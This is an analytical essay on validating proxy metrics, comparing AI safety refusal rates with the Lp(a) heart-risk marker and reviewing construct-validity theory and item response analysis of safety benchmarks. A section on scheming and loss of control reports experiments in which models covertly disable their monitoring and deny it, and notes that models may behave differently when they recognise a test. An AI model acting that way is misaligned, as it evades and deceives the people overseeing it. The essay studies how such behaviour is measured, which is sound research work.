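# Validating Proxy Metrics That Have No Established Link to Their Target

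## What a proxy is and what an established link would be

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of the target, which is what they want to know about but cannot measure directly or soon enough. They infer the target from the proxy, and validation means checking whether that inference holds.

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers measure the result with a proxy called the refusal rate. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) computes this rate by dividing the number of responses that contain stock refusal phrases by the number of queries. For harmful prompts, the paper interprets a higher rate as stronger safety.

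The other comes from cardiology. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a fatty particle in the blood, and genes set most of its level. Cardiologists take a high level as a sign of higher heart attack risk, since people with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest. HeadTopics' *Pelacarsen fails to cut heart risk in major Lp(a) trial* credits this figure to the American Heart Association.

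The two proxies differ in that hospitals can count heart attacks, while nobody can count safety. Most measurements of AI systems also have targets that can't be counted. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of language models and described a common problem in which benchmark scores, training rewards and safety metrics can all improve while the property they stand for remains uncertain.

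A link between a proxy and its target counts as established when evidence supports the particular inference someone wants to draw. The evidence must support that specific inference because the same proxy can be good evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another.

### The basic terms

Some targets, such as depression, honesty or safety, are abstract attributes with no single observable form. Psychologists call such a target a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows up in test performance. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI benchmarks and proposes the construct "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

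A criterion is an observable outcome that people accept as showing the target. For Lp(a), researchers use a count of cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and urgent procedures to reopen arteries. The refusal rate has no such criterion. The closest candidate would be a count of the harms people did with a model's help, which cannot be obtained from a benchmark run.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random measurement error. If true differences between models have a variance of 4 and error adds a variance of 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two language models judge the same responses. The judges' estimates of how often a model refused harmless requests were stable, but their estimates of how often it complied with harmful ones, which matter more for safety,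 varied substantially. Even a perfectly reliable score can measure something other than its intended target.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Stewart and colleagues break such a reading into data, claim and warrant. For a refusal score, the data are the prompts a model passed or failed, and the claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is that one tendency drives all those passes and failures. If several tendencies drive them, the score is a blend of those tendencies.

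Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts a criterion. It is predictive when the criterion is measured later, as when doctors measure Lp(a) today and count heart attacks over the following years. It is concurrent when both are measured at about the same time. Novartis, the Swiss drug company, reports that about 1 in 5 people worldwide have elevated Lp(a), compared with nearly a third of people who develop heart disease early in life, according to HealthDay's *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks* (2026). Neither kind of validity requires an explanation of the score. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer can use a test of manipulating blocks without caring about that skill, as long as the test predicts something the employer does care about.

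Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, classifies HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and SG-Bench as refusal benchmarks. If all three measure refusal, a model that does well on one should do well on the others.

Discriminant evidence shows that a measure is more weakly associated with measures of other constructs than with measures of the same one. For safety, the obvious other construct to check is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Across 21 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but two of the models show the difference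 more clearly. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.16%, so anyone who treated frequent refusal as a sign of safety would pick the wrong model. The compliance figures come from a single judge, but the gap between them is wide.

### Four ways a link can be missing

A construct may have no agreed theory. Cronbach and Meehl defined constructs through statements of the form "people who have this attribute will, in situation X, do Y, with some probability". Each statement is a prediction that test scores may fail to match. There is no accepted list of such statements for the safety of a language model. Stewart and colleagues observe that benchmark suites group bias, toxicity, privacy leakage, refusal and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards) under one heading,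 although these behaviours need not rise and fall together.

Even the narrower heading of refusal covers different aims. HarmBench's developers describe a framework for automated red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. SORRY-Bench's developers say they evaluate safety refusal, and SG-Bench's say they assess how well safety generalises across tasks and types of prompt. Suppose the three scores turned out to correlate at 0.5. Without a theory, nobody could say whether that is reassuring or alarming. (Theories of validity themselves disagree about what a construct has to be before a test can measure it.)

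Elsewhere the theory is serviceable, but no criterion exists to check the score against. Cronbach and Meehl saw this as acute in clinical psychology, where the tester wants to estimate a hypothetical internal state and cannot expect any one behaviour to reveal it cleanly. A better score does not fill the gap. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, a preprint from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts come in sets of three that share a task but differ in biological risk: benign, borderline, or "dual-use", where the knowledge could serve research or harm. As an alternative to the plain refusal rate the team computed Youden's J:

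J = (share of dual-use prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused)

A J of 1 means perfect separation of the two groups, and 0 means none. J is more informative than a refusal rate because a model cannot score well by refusing everything. But the risk labels come from protein databases and government lists of dangerous organisms, and the dual-use prompts are still framed as legitimate research, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse them. J compares refusals only with how the prompts were classified, not with anything that happened afterwards.

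Sometimes everyone accepts the criterion, but it is too slow, rare or dangerous to observe routinely. The trial of pelacarsen, a drug that blocks the body's production of the particle Lp(a), shows how long a slow and rare criterion can take to observe. *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)* (Blaha, 2026) gives the plan, which was to follow 8,323 patients who already had cardiovascular disease until the researchers had counted 993 cardiovascular events. Novartis first expected results in the first half of 2025. Events came more slowly than planned, as BioSpace's *5 Clinical Readouts to Watch in H1 2026* reported, and the company pushed the date back by a year. It announced the outcome in September 2026.

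Validating a proxy can be dangerous. To check refusals of biological requests against real harm, somebody would have to try to build a weapon with and without the model's help. Weidener and colleagues leave open whether cautious refusal filters keep attackers from getting meaningful help or mainly obstruct legitimate research.

The last gap is the easiest to overlook because data are plentiful. Researchers may know that a proxy and its target are correlated without knowing what happens to the target when someone changes the proxy. This was true of Lp(a) before the pelacarsen trial, which was meant to settle a question that "genetic and epidemiological data could not" (European Biotechnology, *Novartis' Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint*). Novartis (2026) announced on 4 September that the drug had lowered Lp(a) but had not reduced cardiovascular events. HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) gives the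 full figures, which were released in November. At 12 months, Lp(a) was 64.4 nmol/L in the pelacarsen group and 233.4 nmol/L in the placebo group. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the pelacarsen group and 12.1% of the placebo group had an event.

Lp(a) failed in the trial as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for how patients feel, function or survive. The trial did not test whether Lp(a) predicts which patients run a higher risk, so doctors may still find it useful for that. European Biotechnology notes that researchers do not yet know whether Lp(a) is the wrong thing to treat or whether a drug has to lower it further, and other companies are still running large trials of similar drugs.

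A proxy can have more than one of these gaps. The refusal rate arguably has all four, depending on how one defines the safety it stands for.

### Four claims behind "the eval is valid"

Engineers who build products on language models test changes offline with evals, which are sets of tasks on which people or other models grade the system's output. An engineer who calls an eval valid may mean any of four things. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, separates these four claims by the unit each one concerns. The last column below adds a decision that fits each unit.

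| Claim | Unit | Typical evidence | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level: an automated judge agrees with humans | One output | Judge's labels beside human labels | Letting the judge replace human graders |
| Cross-system: the score ranks systems as people would | One model | Benchmark scores beside human preferences | Choosing among existing models |
| Unit-level: the proxy tracks the outcome within individuals | One user or patient | Proxy and outcome for the same person | Deciding which person needs attention |
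| Trial-level: changes in the proxy predict changes in the target | One intervention | Effects on both, across many past interventions | Releasing a change, or approving a drug, on the proxy alone |

Most teams collect evidence for the top two rows and then make the decision in the bottom one. In Schultzberg's example of how this goes wrong, a judge recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones, which most teams would accept. A new version of the product raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, but the judge is 3 percentage points worse at recognising good outputs from the new version than from the old one, perhaps because it favours text that resembles its own. The measured change is −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline, and adding more tasks makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

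Claims that compare systems depend heavily on what the ranking is for. In Weidener and colleagues' test of 19 models, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 the highest. A third of the prompts were benign, so Kimi K2.6 must have refused more than four fifths of those, yet it would rank as the safest model by refusal rate. xAI's Grok 4.20 best separated benign from dual-use prompts, with a J of 0.787, but came seventh by refusal rate. Even a ranking that everyone accepts only orders the models. A buyer deciding whether the top model is safe enough to use also needs to know what rate of harm its score corresponds to.

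The unit-level claim has a loose and a strict form. The loose form says that people with a higher proxy value have worse outcomes, which is enough for a doctor deciding whom to watch closely. The strict form, which Schultzberg takes from the statistician Prentice, requires that a treatment affect the outcome only through the proxy. Teams that run offline evals usually cannot test either form, because the eval grades outputs on a task set, the outcome is about user behaviour, and no user appears in both.

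Schultzberg proves that neither the strict form nor the trial-level claim guarantees the other. In a made-up example, two product changes each raise the eval score by 2 points. Under the first, users with higher-scoring replies get more of their problems solved, while under the second they get fewer solved, because the replies score well by being long. In both cases the whole effect on the outcome goes through the score, so the strict unit-level condition holds. Yet a team that knows only that the score went up cannot tell whether users gained or lost. Conversely, if every change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount but in different users, the score predicts the effect of every change perfectly, even though Prentice's condition fails each time.

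Evidence for a trial-level claim has to come from several interventions, because the effects of one intervention on the proxy and the target cannot show whether the relationship is stable or peculiar to that intervention. In its trial, pelacarsen greatly lowered Lp(a) but had no effect on events. That is ample reason to give up on pelacarsen, but it is weaker evidence about the next drug that lowers Lp(a) by a different mechanism or by a larger amount.

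Schultzberg also applied the analysis to real data from headline experiments run by the media site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the target outcome was clicks. Across 183 headline changes, the measurements were good, with a reliability of 0.93 for the effects on the rating and 0.74 for the effects on clicks. After correction for the remaining noise, the effects on the rating accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. This weak link is not very surprising, because clarity and clicks are different targets. A judge that rated how tempting each headline was might have predicted the effects on clicks better, but a team would have to run a new comparison of its ratings with the click results to find out.

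## Defining the target when theory is thin

Validating a proxy begins with a written claim about what the score shows, which systems or people it applies to, and what someone will decide because of it. "This chatbot is safe" leaves most of that out. A fuller claim might be that the chatbot will help members of the public plan violence in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, so its developer can release it without human reviewers. That claim may be false, but people can agree on what evidence would count for or against it.

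Most of the important words in such claims have several meanings. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) borrow a distinction from Wallach and colleagues between a background concept, which covers everything people mean by a term, and a systematised concept, the one definition chosen for a particular purpose. Their example is mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know whether a model's answers are accurate enough for an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how the model's mathematics compares with a person's. A high score could answer the engineer's question without answering the cognitive scientist's, so a test designer has to choose a meaning before checking whether the test measures it.

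Leaving out the population can do as much damage as a vague word. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give an example that uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic. On a benchmark, the model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. The researchers then took the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and estimated how often users would get a harmful reply:

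exposure per query = (1 − refusal rate) × (share of real queries in that category)

For self-harm this comes to 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 query in 90,000, and for sexual content 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 1 in 110. (Yu and colleagues print 0.0012 for sexual content, but their own inputs give 0.009.) The model complied about 7 times as often with the sexual requests on the benchmark, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about 800 times as high. The estimate assumes that the model responds to real requests as it does to benchmark prompts, and it ignores how serious each kind of harm is. Even so, how often a model complies with harmful prompts is clearly a separate target from how often its users receive harmful replies.

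The claim should state the score's intended use because people reuse scores for decisions the test's designers never had in mind. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including when regulators classify general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. A test that researchers built to compare models can therefore help determine a developer's legal duties. Using the test for that purpose involves a new claim, which needs its own evidence.

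### Validating a measure before there is a theory

A clear claim about honesty still relies on some idea of what honesty is. Without a theory to supply that idea, it is unclear whether validation can start. Psychologists and test designers have argued about this since the 1950s, and their main accounts of validity differ on whether it can.

Cronbach and Meehl treated the predictive statements that define a construct as laws and called the system of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect the construct to observable things, and others connect it to other constructs. To validate a test, a researcher assumes that it measures the construct, derives predictions from the network, and checks them.

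Their main example is an imaginary Test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. Someone who says that Test X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Those results fit the anxiety interpretation and make ambition an unlikely explanation.

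Cronbach and Meehl thought this kind of work could begin with a very crude network. In the early stages of a construct, they wrote, "little or no theory in the usual sense" need be involved, and a list of things that ought to go together will do. They imagined a researcher who builds an intelligence test out of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge, spotting similarities, reaction time and a few other tasks. The first four correlate with one another and the rest don't, so the researcher redefines intelligence as skill with words. Then a block puzzle explained entirely in mime correlates strongly with those four, and the researcher has to revise the definition again.

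This flexibility is also the main weakness of the account. When a prediction fails, the researcher can blame the test, the network or the experiment, and if the network is thin, the researcher can nearly always blame something other than the test. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required anyone who changes the network to test the new version on fresh data, and added that a claim cannot survive repeated negative results. This rule helps only if researchers follow it, and Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them do. He writes that psychologists use the term "construct validity" widely but rarely test a measure against an explicit network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

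Schimmack's remedy is to apply Cronbach and Meehl's method properly. A more basic complaint is that the method lets researchers avoid asking what their construct is. A wellbeing questionnaire that correlates as expected with health, income and three older wellbeing questionnaires would pass, even if nobody had decided whether wellbeing means feeling good, getting what one wants, or something else. A defender could reply that Cronbach and Meehl never allowed this, because they said researchers must set out their theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and people who define wellbeing differently should be able to find cases where their definitions predict different scores. Researchers have to look for those cases, such as people who are content because they have given up on what they wanted, and a table of expected correlations doesn't show that they have done so.

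Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), combined the separate types of validity into one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. In an earlier report, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", which new findings can raise or lower. On this view, researchers can start validating before they have a theory, but a thin theory will support only a weak judgement.

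Messick also named two ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the test also measures something extra, as when a science exam contains such difficult prose that poor readers fail it. Deciding what counts as extra requires a definition of the construct. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas is extra in a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, without an agreed definition of model safety, nobody can say whether a tendency to refuse politely worded medical questions is part of the target or an error in the measurement.

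Messick's account, controversially, counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what people say it means, and whether a particular use of it is justified. A thermometer can be accurate even if a school uses it to send the wrong children home. Messick had partly anticipated this objection by separating harms that follow from an accurate measurement, which he regarded as problems of social policy, from harms that arise because the test is too narrow or contaminated. Only the latter indicate a flaw in the measurement. That reply seems adequate, but it gives consequences a smaller role than Messick's broad definition suggests, as clues to where the measurement might have failed.

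The test theorist Michael Kane asks whoever proposes a score to lay out the whole argument from the observed performance to the decision. For a refusal rate, the argument might run like this:

1. The model refused 95 of the 100 harmful prompts in the test.
2. It would refuse about 95% of similar prompts.
3. It would refuse about 95% of the dangerous requests that real users send.
4. Fewer people will come to harm than if it complied.
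5. The developer can therefore release it.

Each step after the first relies on an assumption that people can test or dispute. Under Kane's approach, an interpretation is valid if its proponents state it clearly and support it with appropriate evidence. A poorly defined interpretation is not valid, however good the data are. The need for theory therefore depends on the claim. Getting from step 1 to step 2 takes sound sampling and no theory of safety, but getting to step 4 takes an account of how refusals prevent harm.

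Developers could validate any metric by narrowing the claim they make for it. A company could show only that its model refuses prompts like those in the test and leave customers to conclude that the model is safe. Kane's approach covers uses of a score as well as interpretations, so if the company or a customer relies on the score for a release decision, the argument includes steps 3 to 5 even if nobody has written them down. In practice, somebody still has to notice that those steps are missing.

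In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Prediction alone does not meet this standard. Among schoolchildren, height predicts vocabulary quite well because both increase with age, but a larger vocabulary does not make a child taller, so height is not a valid measure of vocabulary.

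Borsboom and colleagues distinguish whether a test is valid from whether anyone knows it is. A test can be valid before there is any theory, because causes operate whether or not people understand them. Showing that it is valid is much harder. They argue that researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores, and stop looking for evidence of validity in the attribute's correlations with other attributes. Of the accounts here, theirs requires the most theory before researchers can say they have validated a test.

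Some targets may not cause anything. A cost-of-living index summarises the prices of bread, rent and fuel, but it does not make bread expensive. "Safety" may likewise summarise many behaviours that have separate causes. Borsboom and colleagues could accept this and say that such a score is an index and does not measure an attribute. Its designers would then have to defend what they included and how they weighted it, instead of showing that a single attribute drives the score. Statistical tests can help to tell these cases apart, but a designer should decide which kind of target the score has before collecting data.

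### What early thermometers had

Temperature is the best-known example of something people measured before they had a theory to explain it. Cronbach and Meehl used it to illustrate what they called the "bootstraps" effect, in which a measure can end up better than the criterion people first used to check it.

People first judged how hot things were by touch. A column of mercury has no obvious connection to hotness, but people found that it expanded when things felt hotter, and that different observers agreed well when they used it. Using the thermometer also made other patterns more regular. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose in almost a straight line with the mercury. Eventually physicists worked out the kinetic theory, which explains heat, and why mercury expands, through the motion of particles too small to see. By then touch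 had become a minor and rather unreliable source of evidence about temperature.

Several of these checks need no theory of heat. If two thermometers of the same design give different readings in the same bath of water, at least one is wrong, and the maker can adjust the design until they agree. Thermometers of the same design can still share an error, so the maker can also compare a mercury thermometer with one that uses a very different material, such as a gas. The two are less likely to be wrong in the same way. A maker who repeats these comparisons can keep correcting the instruments without ever knowing the true temperature of anything.

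This worked because the world was cooperative in some specific ways:

- **People shared a rough starting point.** Almost everyone agrees that boiling water is hotter than ice.
- **Some states recur.** Ice melts today much as it did yesterday, so a maker can go back to the same point and see whether the instrument gives the same reading.
- **Unlike instruments moved together.** Mercury and gas pressure both followed the same ordering, which suggested that one quantity was affecting them both.
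- **The object did not react to the test.** Water does not behave differently because it has recognised a thermometer.

Wellbeing has the first of these to some extent, since people can usually say whether their lives are going well or badly, but it has nothing like a melting point. Researchers can't return a person to a state in which everyone agrees their wellbeing is the same as last time, so when a questionnaire score changes, they can't easily tell whether the person or the questionnaire has changed.

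Scheming, which usually means that an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers while pursuing them, is hard to identify reliably. The closest thing to direct observation is a researcher's impression from reading transcripts, and researchers disagree about what the same transcript shows. They could train a model to deceive and use it as a known example for comparison, but trained deception may not resemble deception that arises by itself. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

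Researchers can start to trust a measure over its original criterion before they have evidence that justifies doing so. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first gained acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements. But in 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the test and look for what was distorting the child's schoolwork or the teachers' opinions. That was reasonable to the extent that the scores had proved more regular than the teachers' judgements in other ways. Trusting a new AI benchmark over expert reviewers in its first month would be unreasonable, because nobody would yet know whether the benchmark improved any other prediction.

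### How AI benchmarks define their targets

Many AI benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 52.2% were widely agreed and the rest were contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often had contested targets such as "harmlessness".

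These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts also differ on whether a definition counts as "contested". But the reviewers would have to be wrong about a great many papers for agreed definitions to be the norm.

A contested definition can still be a good one. A designer who picks one meaning of "harmlessness" and states it clearly has done what Kane asks, even if others would have picked another. It is more worrying that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measures its target, even though the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, such as an argument that the design captures what users want. Branford and Kraft go a little too far when they conclude from these findings that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. As Borsboom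 and colleagues would insist, a benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, although its users have no good reason to assume that it is.

Bean and colleagues also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their target as a composite of several abilities, which they recommend measuring separately. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, might include recognising what a user intends and producing output in a set format. Format is a good example of Messick's irrelevant variance, because models can find a particular output format difficult in itself, and 21.1% of the benchmarks required one. A reasoning benchmark may mark a model wrong for misplacing a bracket even if it knows the answer.

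Safety benchmarks also have a coverage problem. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 of them by the kind of risk they test for. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of a familiar kind of failure, such as new jailbreaks. Five test for problems that researchers have documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treat as safety issues, and only two are designed to find behaviour that nobody anticipated.

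A company that wants to know whether its model repeats a familiar stereotype should use a test for that known risk, but it would be a mistake to read the score as a measure of safety in general. Designers do little to prevent this mistake, since only 34% of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit statement of which risks they leave out. The scoring is often crude as well. Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those have a principled reason for where the lines are drawn. Counting an insult and a bomb recipe as one failure each treats them as equally unsafe, probably without anyone intending it.

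### Scheming and loss of control

The difficulties are greatest for targets that people have debated at length but rarely, if ever, observed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of an AI system. The properties include strategic deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation) and autonomous replication (copying itself without help).

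Uuk and colleagues first define loss of control as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A system that is only erratic would fit that definition, so they narrow their study to systems that resist correction because they seek power. They leave out gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer oversee what is decided. Readers who worry mainly about the gradual kind will learn little from the study's verdicts, but they can at least see that from the definition.

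Three authors then independently rated each study as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on construct validity, content validity (whether the study covers the property's full scope) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). They settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly "caution" ratings made it "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on which way the results pointed, and mostly "reasonable" ratings made it "highly" plausible or implausible.

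The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No property reached "highly plausible", and no study achieved high external validity. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, and was rated weakly plausible. The studies cover models available up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about newer ones. The overall verdict was only "weakly plausible" even though choosing studies partly for their influence probably favours striking positive results.

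In a typical deception experiment, researchers give a model a goal, let it discover that its operators plan to do something that conflicts with the goal, and watch whether it acts in secret. Uuk and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns under artificial prompts. A model that lies may be working towards its goal, or it may be continuing a story in which a lie is the obvious next event.

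Cronbach and Meehl noted that if one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test works. The word "scheming" has the same problem. A researcher who counts any covert act against the operators will see the experiments as clear demonstrations of scheming, while one who requires a lasting goal of the model's own will see almost no evidence of it. Repeating the same experiment may not resolve their disagreement, because they define the word differently.

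In the experiment's situation, a model that switches off its monitoring is dangerous whether it is continuing a story or pursuing a goal. But developers also want to know what the model will do elsewhere, and the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model is continuing a story, covert behaviour should become rarer when researchers remove the dramatic cues from the prompt. If it is pursuing a goal, the behaviour should persist without those cues, stop when secrecy no longer helps, and take another form when researchers block the first route. These predictions are not a full theory of scheming, but they form a small network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl thought sufficient for a start. Researchers should also say beforehand which results would make them drop the claim.

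Situational awareness shows how much can depend on the definition. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would make it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". Much of the difficulty is that a model may state correct facts about itself because it memorised them from training text. If situational awareness means being able to report such facts, memorising them is enough. If it means using facts about the present situation to decide what to do, a quiz about the model's name and developer is nearly irrelevant. Researchers then need a test in which the right action depends on something the model could not have memorised.

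Uuk and colleagues add that weak evidence does not refute the theoretical arguments for loss of control, since the tests have serious gaps and the danger may appear only in more capable models. Both points are fair, but they also mean that a negative result from current tests would hardly count against the theory, so a positive result should not count for much in its favor. People who hold the theory could help by saying what it predicts for current models.

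Until then, the smaller claim is safer. Researchers can already check a claim such as "In these 100 tasks, when the prompt set up a conflict of goals, the model disabled its monitoring in 12 and denied it in 9", and that result may be reason enough to keep the model away from its own monitoring settings. The claim "The model schemes" would justify much stronger measures, such as withdrawing the model, but it requires evidence that the model has a goal of its own and that this goal caused the behaviour.

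## Checking whether the score measures one thing

A benchmark score is usually an average of pass-or-fail results, and anyone can calculate an average even if the items have nothing in common. Treating the score as a measure of one attribute assumes that one attribute produced the results. Researchers can test that assumption with the item responses alone, before they have a criterion or a second measure.

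Stewart and colleagues tested it on HELM Safety, Stanford University's leaderboard of safety benchmarks. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure harmful refusal. Three (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest) were saturated, meaning that almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. A saturated dataset might still separate weaker models, but its scores vary too little to show whether the answers reflect one attribute or several. That left HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%.

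### Item response theory

Suppose models pass 90% of one kind of prompt and 50% of another. The two kinds might measure different attributes, or they might measure the same attribute with harder prompts in the second group. The averages can't settle this. Item response theory can help, because it estimates how hard each item is along with the ability of each test-taker. One common version is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

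P(model i passes item j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's position on the latent variable. Test designers call this ability, although in this case it would be a tendency to refuse. The item's difficulty, b_j, is the value of θ_i at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a_j, is how sharply that chance rises around that point.

If an item has a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, those figures become 95% and 5%, so the item separates the two models better. With a discrimination of 0, every model has the same chance of passing, so the item can't be used to tell them apart.

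Nobody can observe θ, a or b directly, so software estimates them by searching for the values that make the recorded passes and fails most probable. With these estimates, testers can use far fewer questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They then picked three sets of 25 informative questions, and the estimate from each set was within about 5% of a standard deviation of the estimate from the full collection.

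The formula contains only one θ for each model, so two models with the same θ must have the same chance of passing any given item. Any variation that ability and difficulty don't explain should be noise. If some models consistently do better on copyright prompts than their θ predicts, a single θ is not enough to describe each model.

### Does one latent variable predict the answers?

The obvious remedy is to give each model several θs. Extra parameters nearly always improve a statistical model's fit to the data, even when they mean nothing, so Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits.

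The table had 81 language models and 398 items. The items were 199 direct harmful requests ("standard"), 99 harmful requests placed in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two of the 81 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, graded every response on a five-point scale, including their own. A response passed only if both gave it the top mark.

Log-loss measures how well the statistical model predicts. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened, so lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

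| Statistical model | Latent variables | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch model (all items have equal discrimination) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter model (adds a minimum chance of passing each item) | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, any item can depend on any variable | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| 2PL, separate variables for standard, contextual and copyright items | 3 | 0.258 |
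| 2PL, separate variables for HarmBench's seven harm topics | 7 | 0.255 |

The figure of 0.470 makes the evidence against a single dimension look stronger than it is. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so the best possible 2PL must fit the training data at least as well. But Stewart and colleagues' fit statistics imply a worse training log-loss for the one-variable 2PL (about 0.47) than for the Rasch model (about 0.31), so the software probably failed to find good parameter values for the 2PL.

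The fair comparison, which Stewart and colleagues also emphasise, is between the best one-variable model, at 0.322, and the three-variable model, at 0.258. The three-variable model did better in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067. It typically gave the actual result a probability of about 77%, against 72% for the best one-variable model. This is good evidence that one dimension is too few, but it does not establish that three is the right number, since seven did about equally well. Stewart and colleagues preferred the three-variable model because it needs fewer parameters.

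The copyright items cause much of the trouble. The standard and contextual variables correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. This is plausibly because, as Stewart and colleagues suggest, reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, whereas declining a dangerous request depends on whether the model classifies it as harmful.

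With the copyright items removed, adding a second variable reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The two-variable model still had lower log-loss in every split, but the gap was much smaller than with those items included, and even this gap may be overstated if the one-variable 2PL model fitted badly again. HarmBench without the copyright items is arguably close enough to a single scale to rank models roughly, but not to make fine comparisons.

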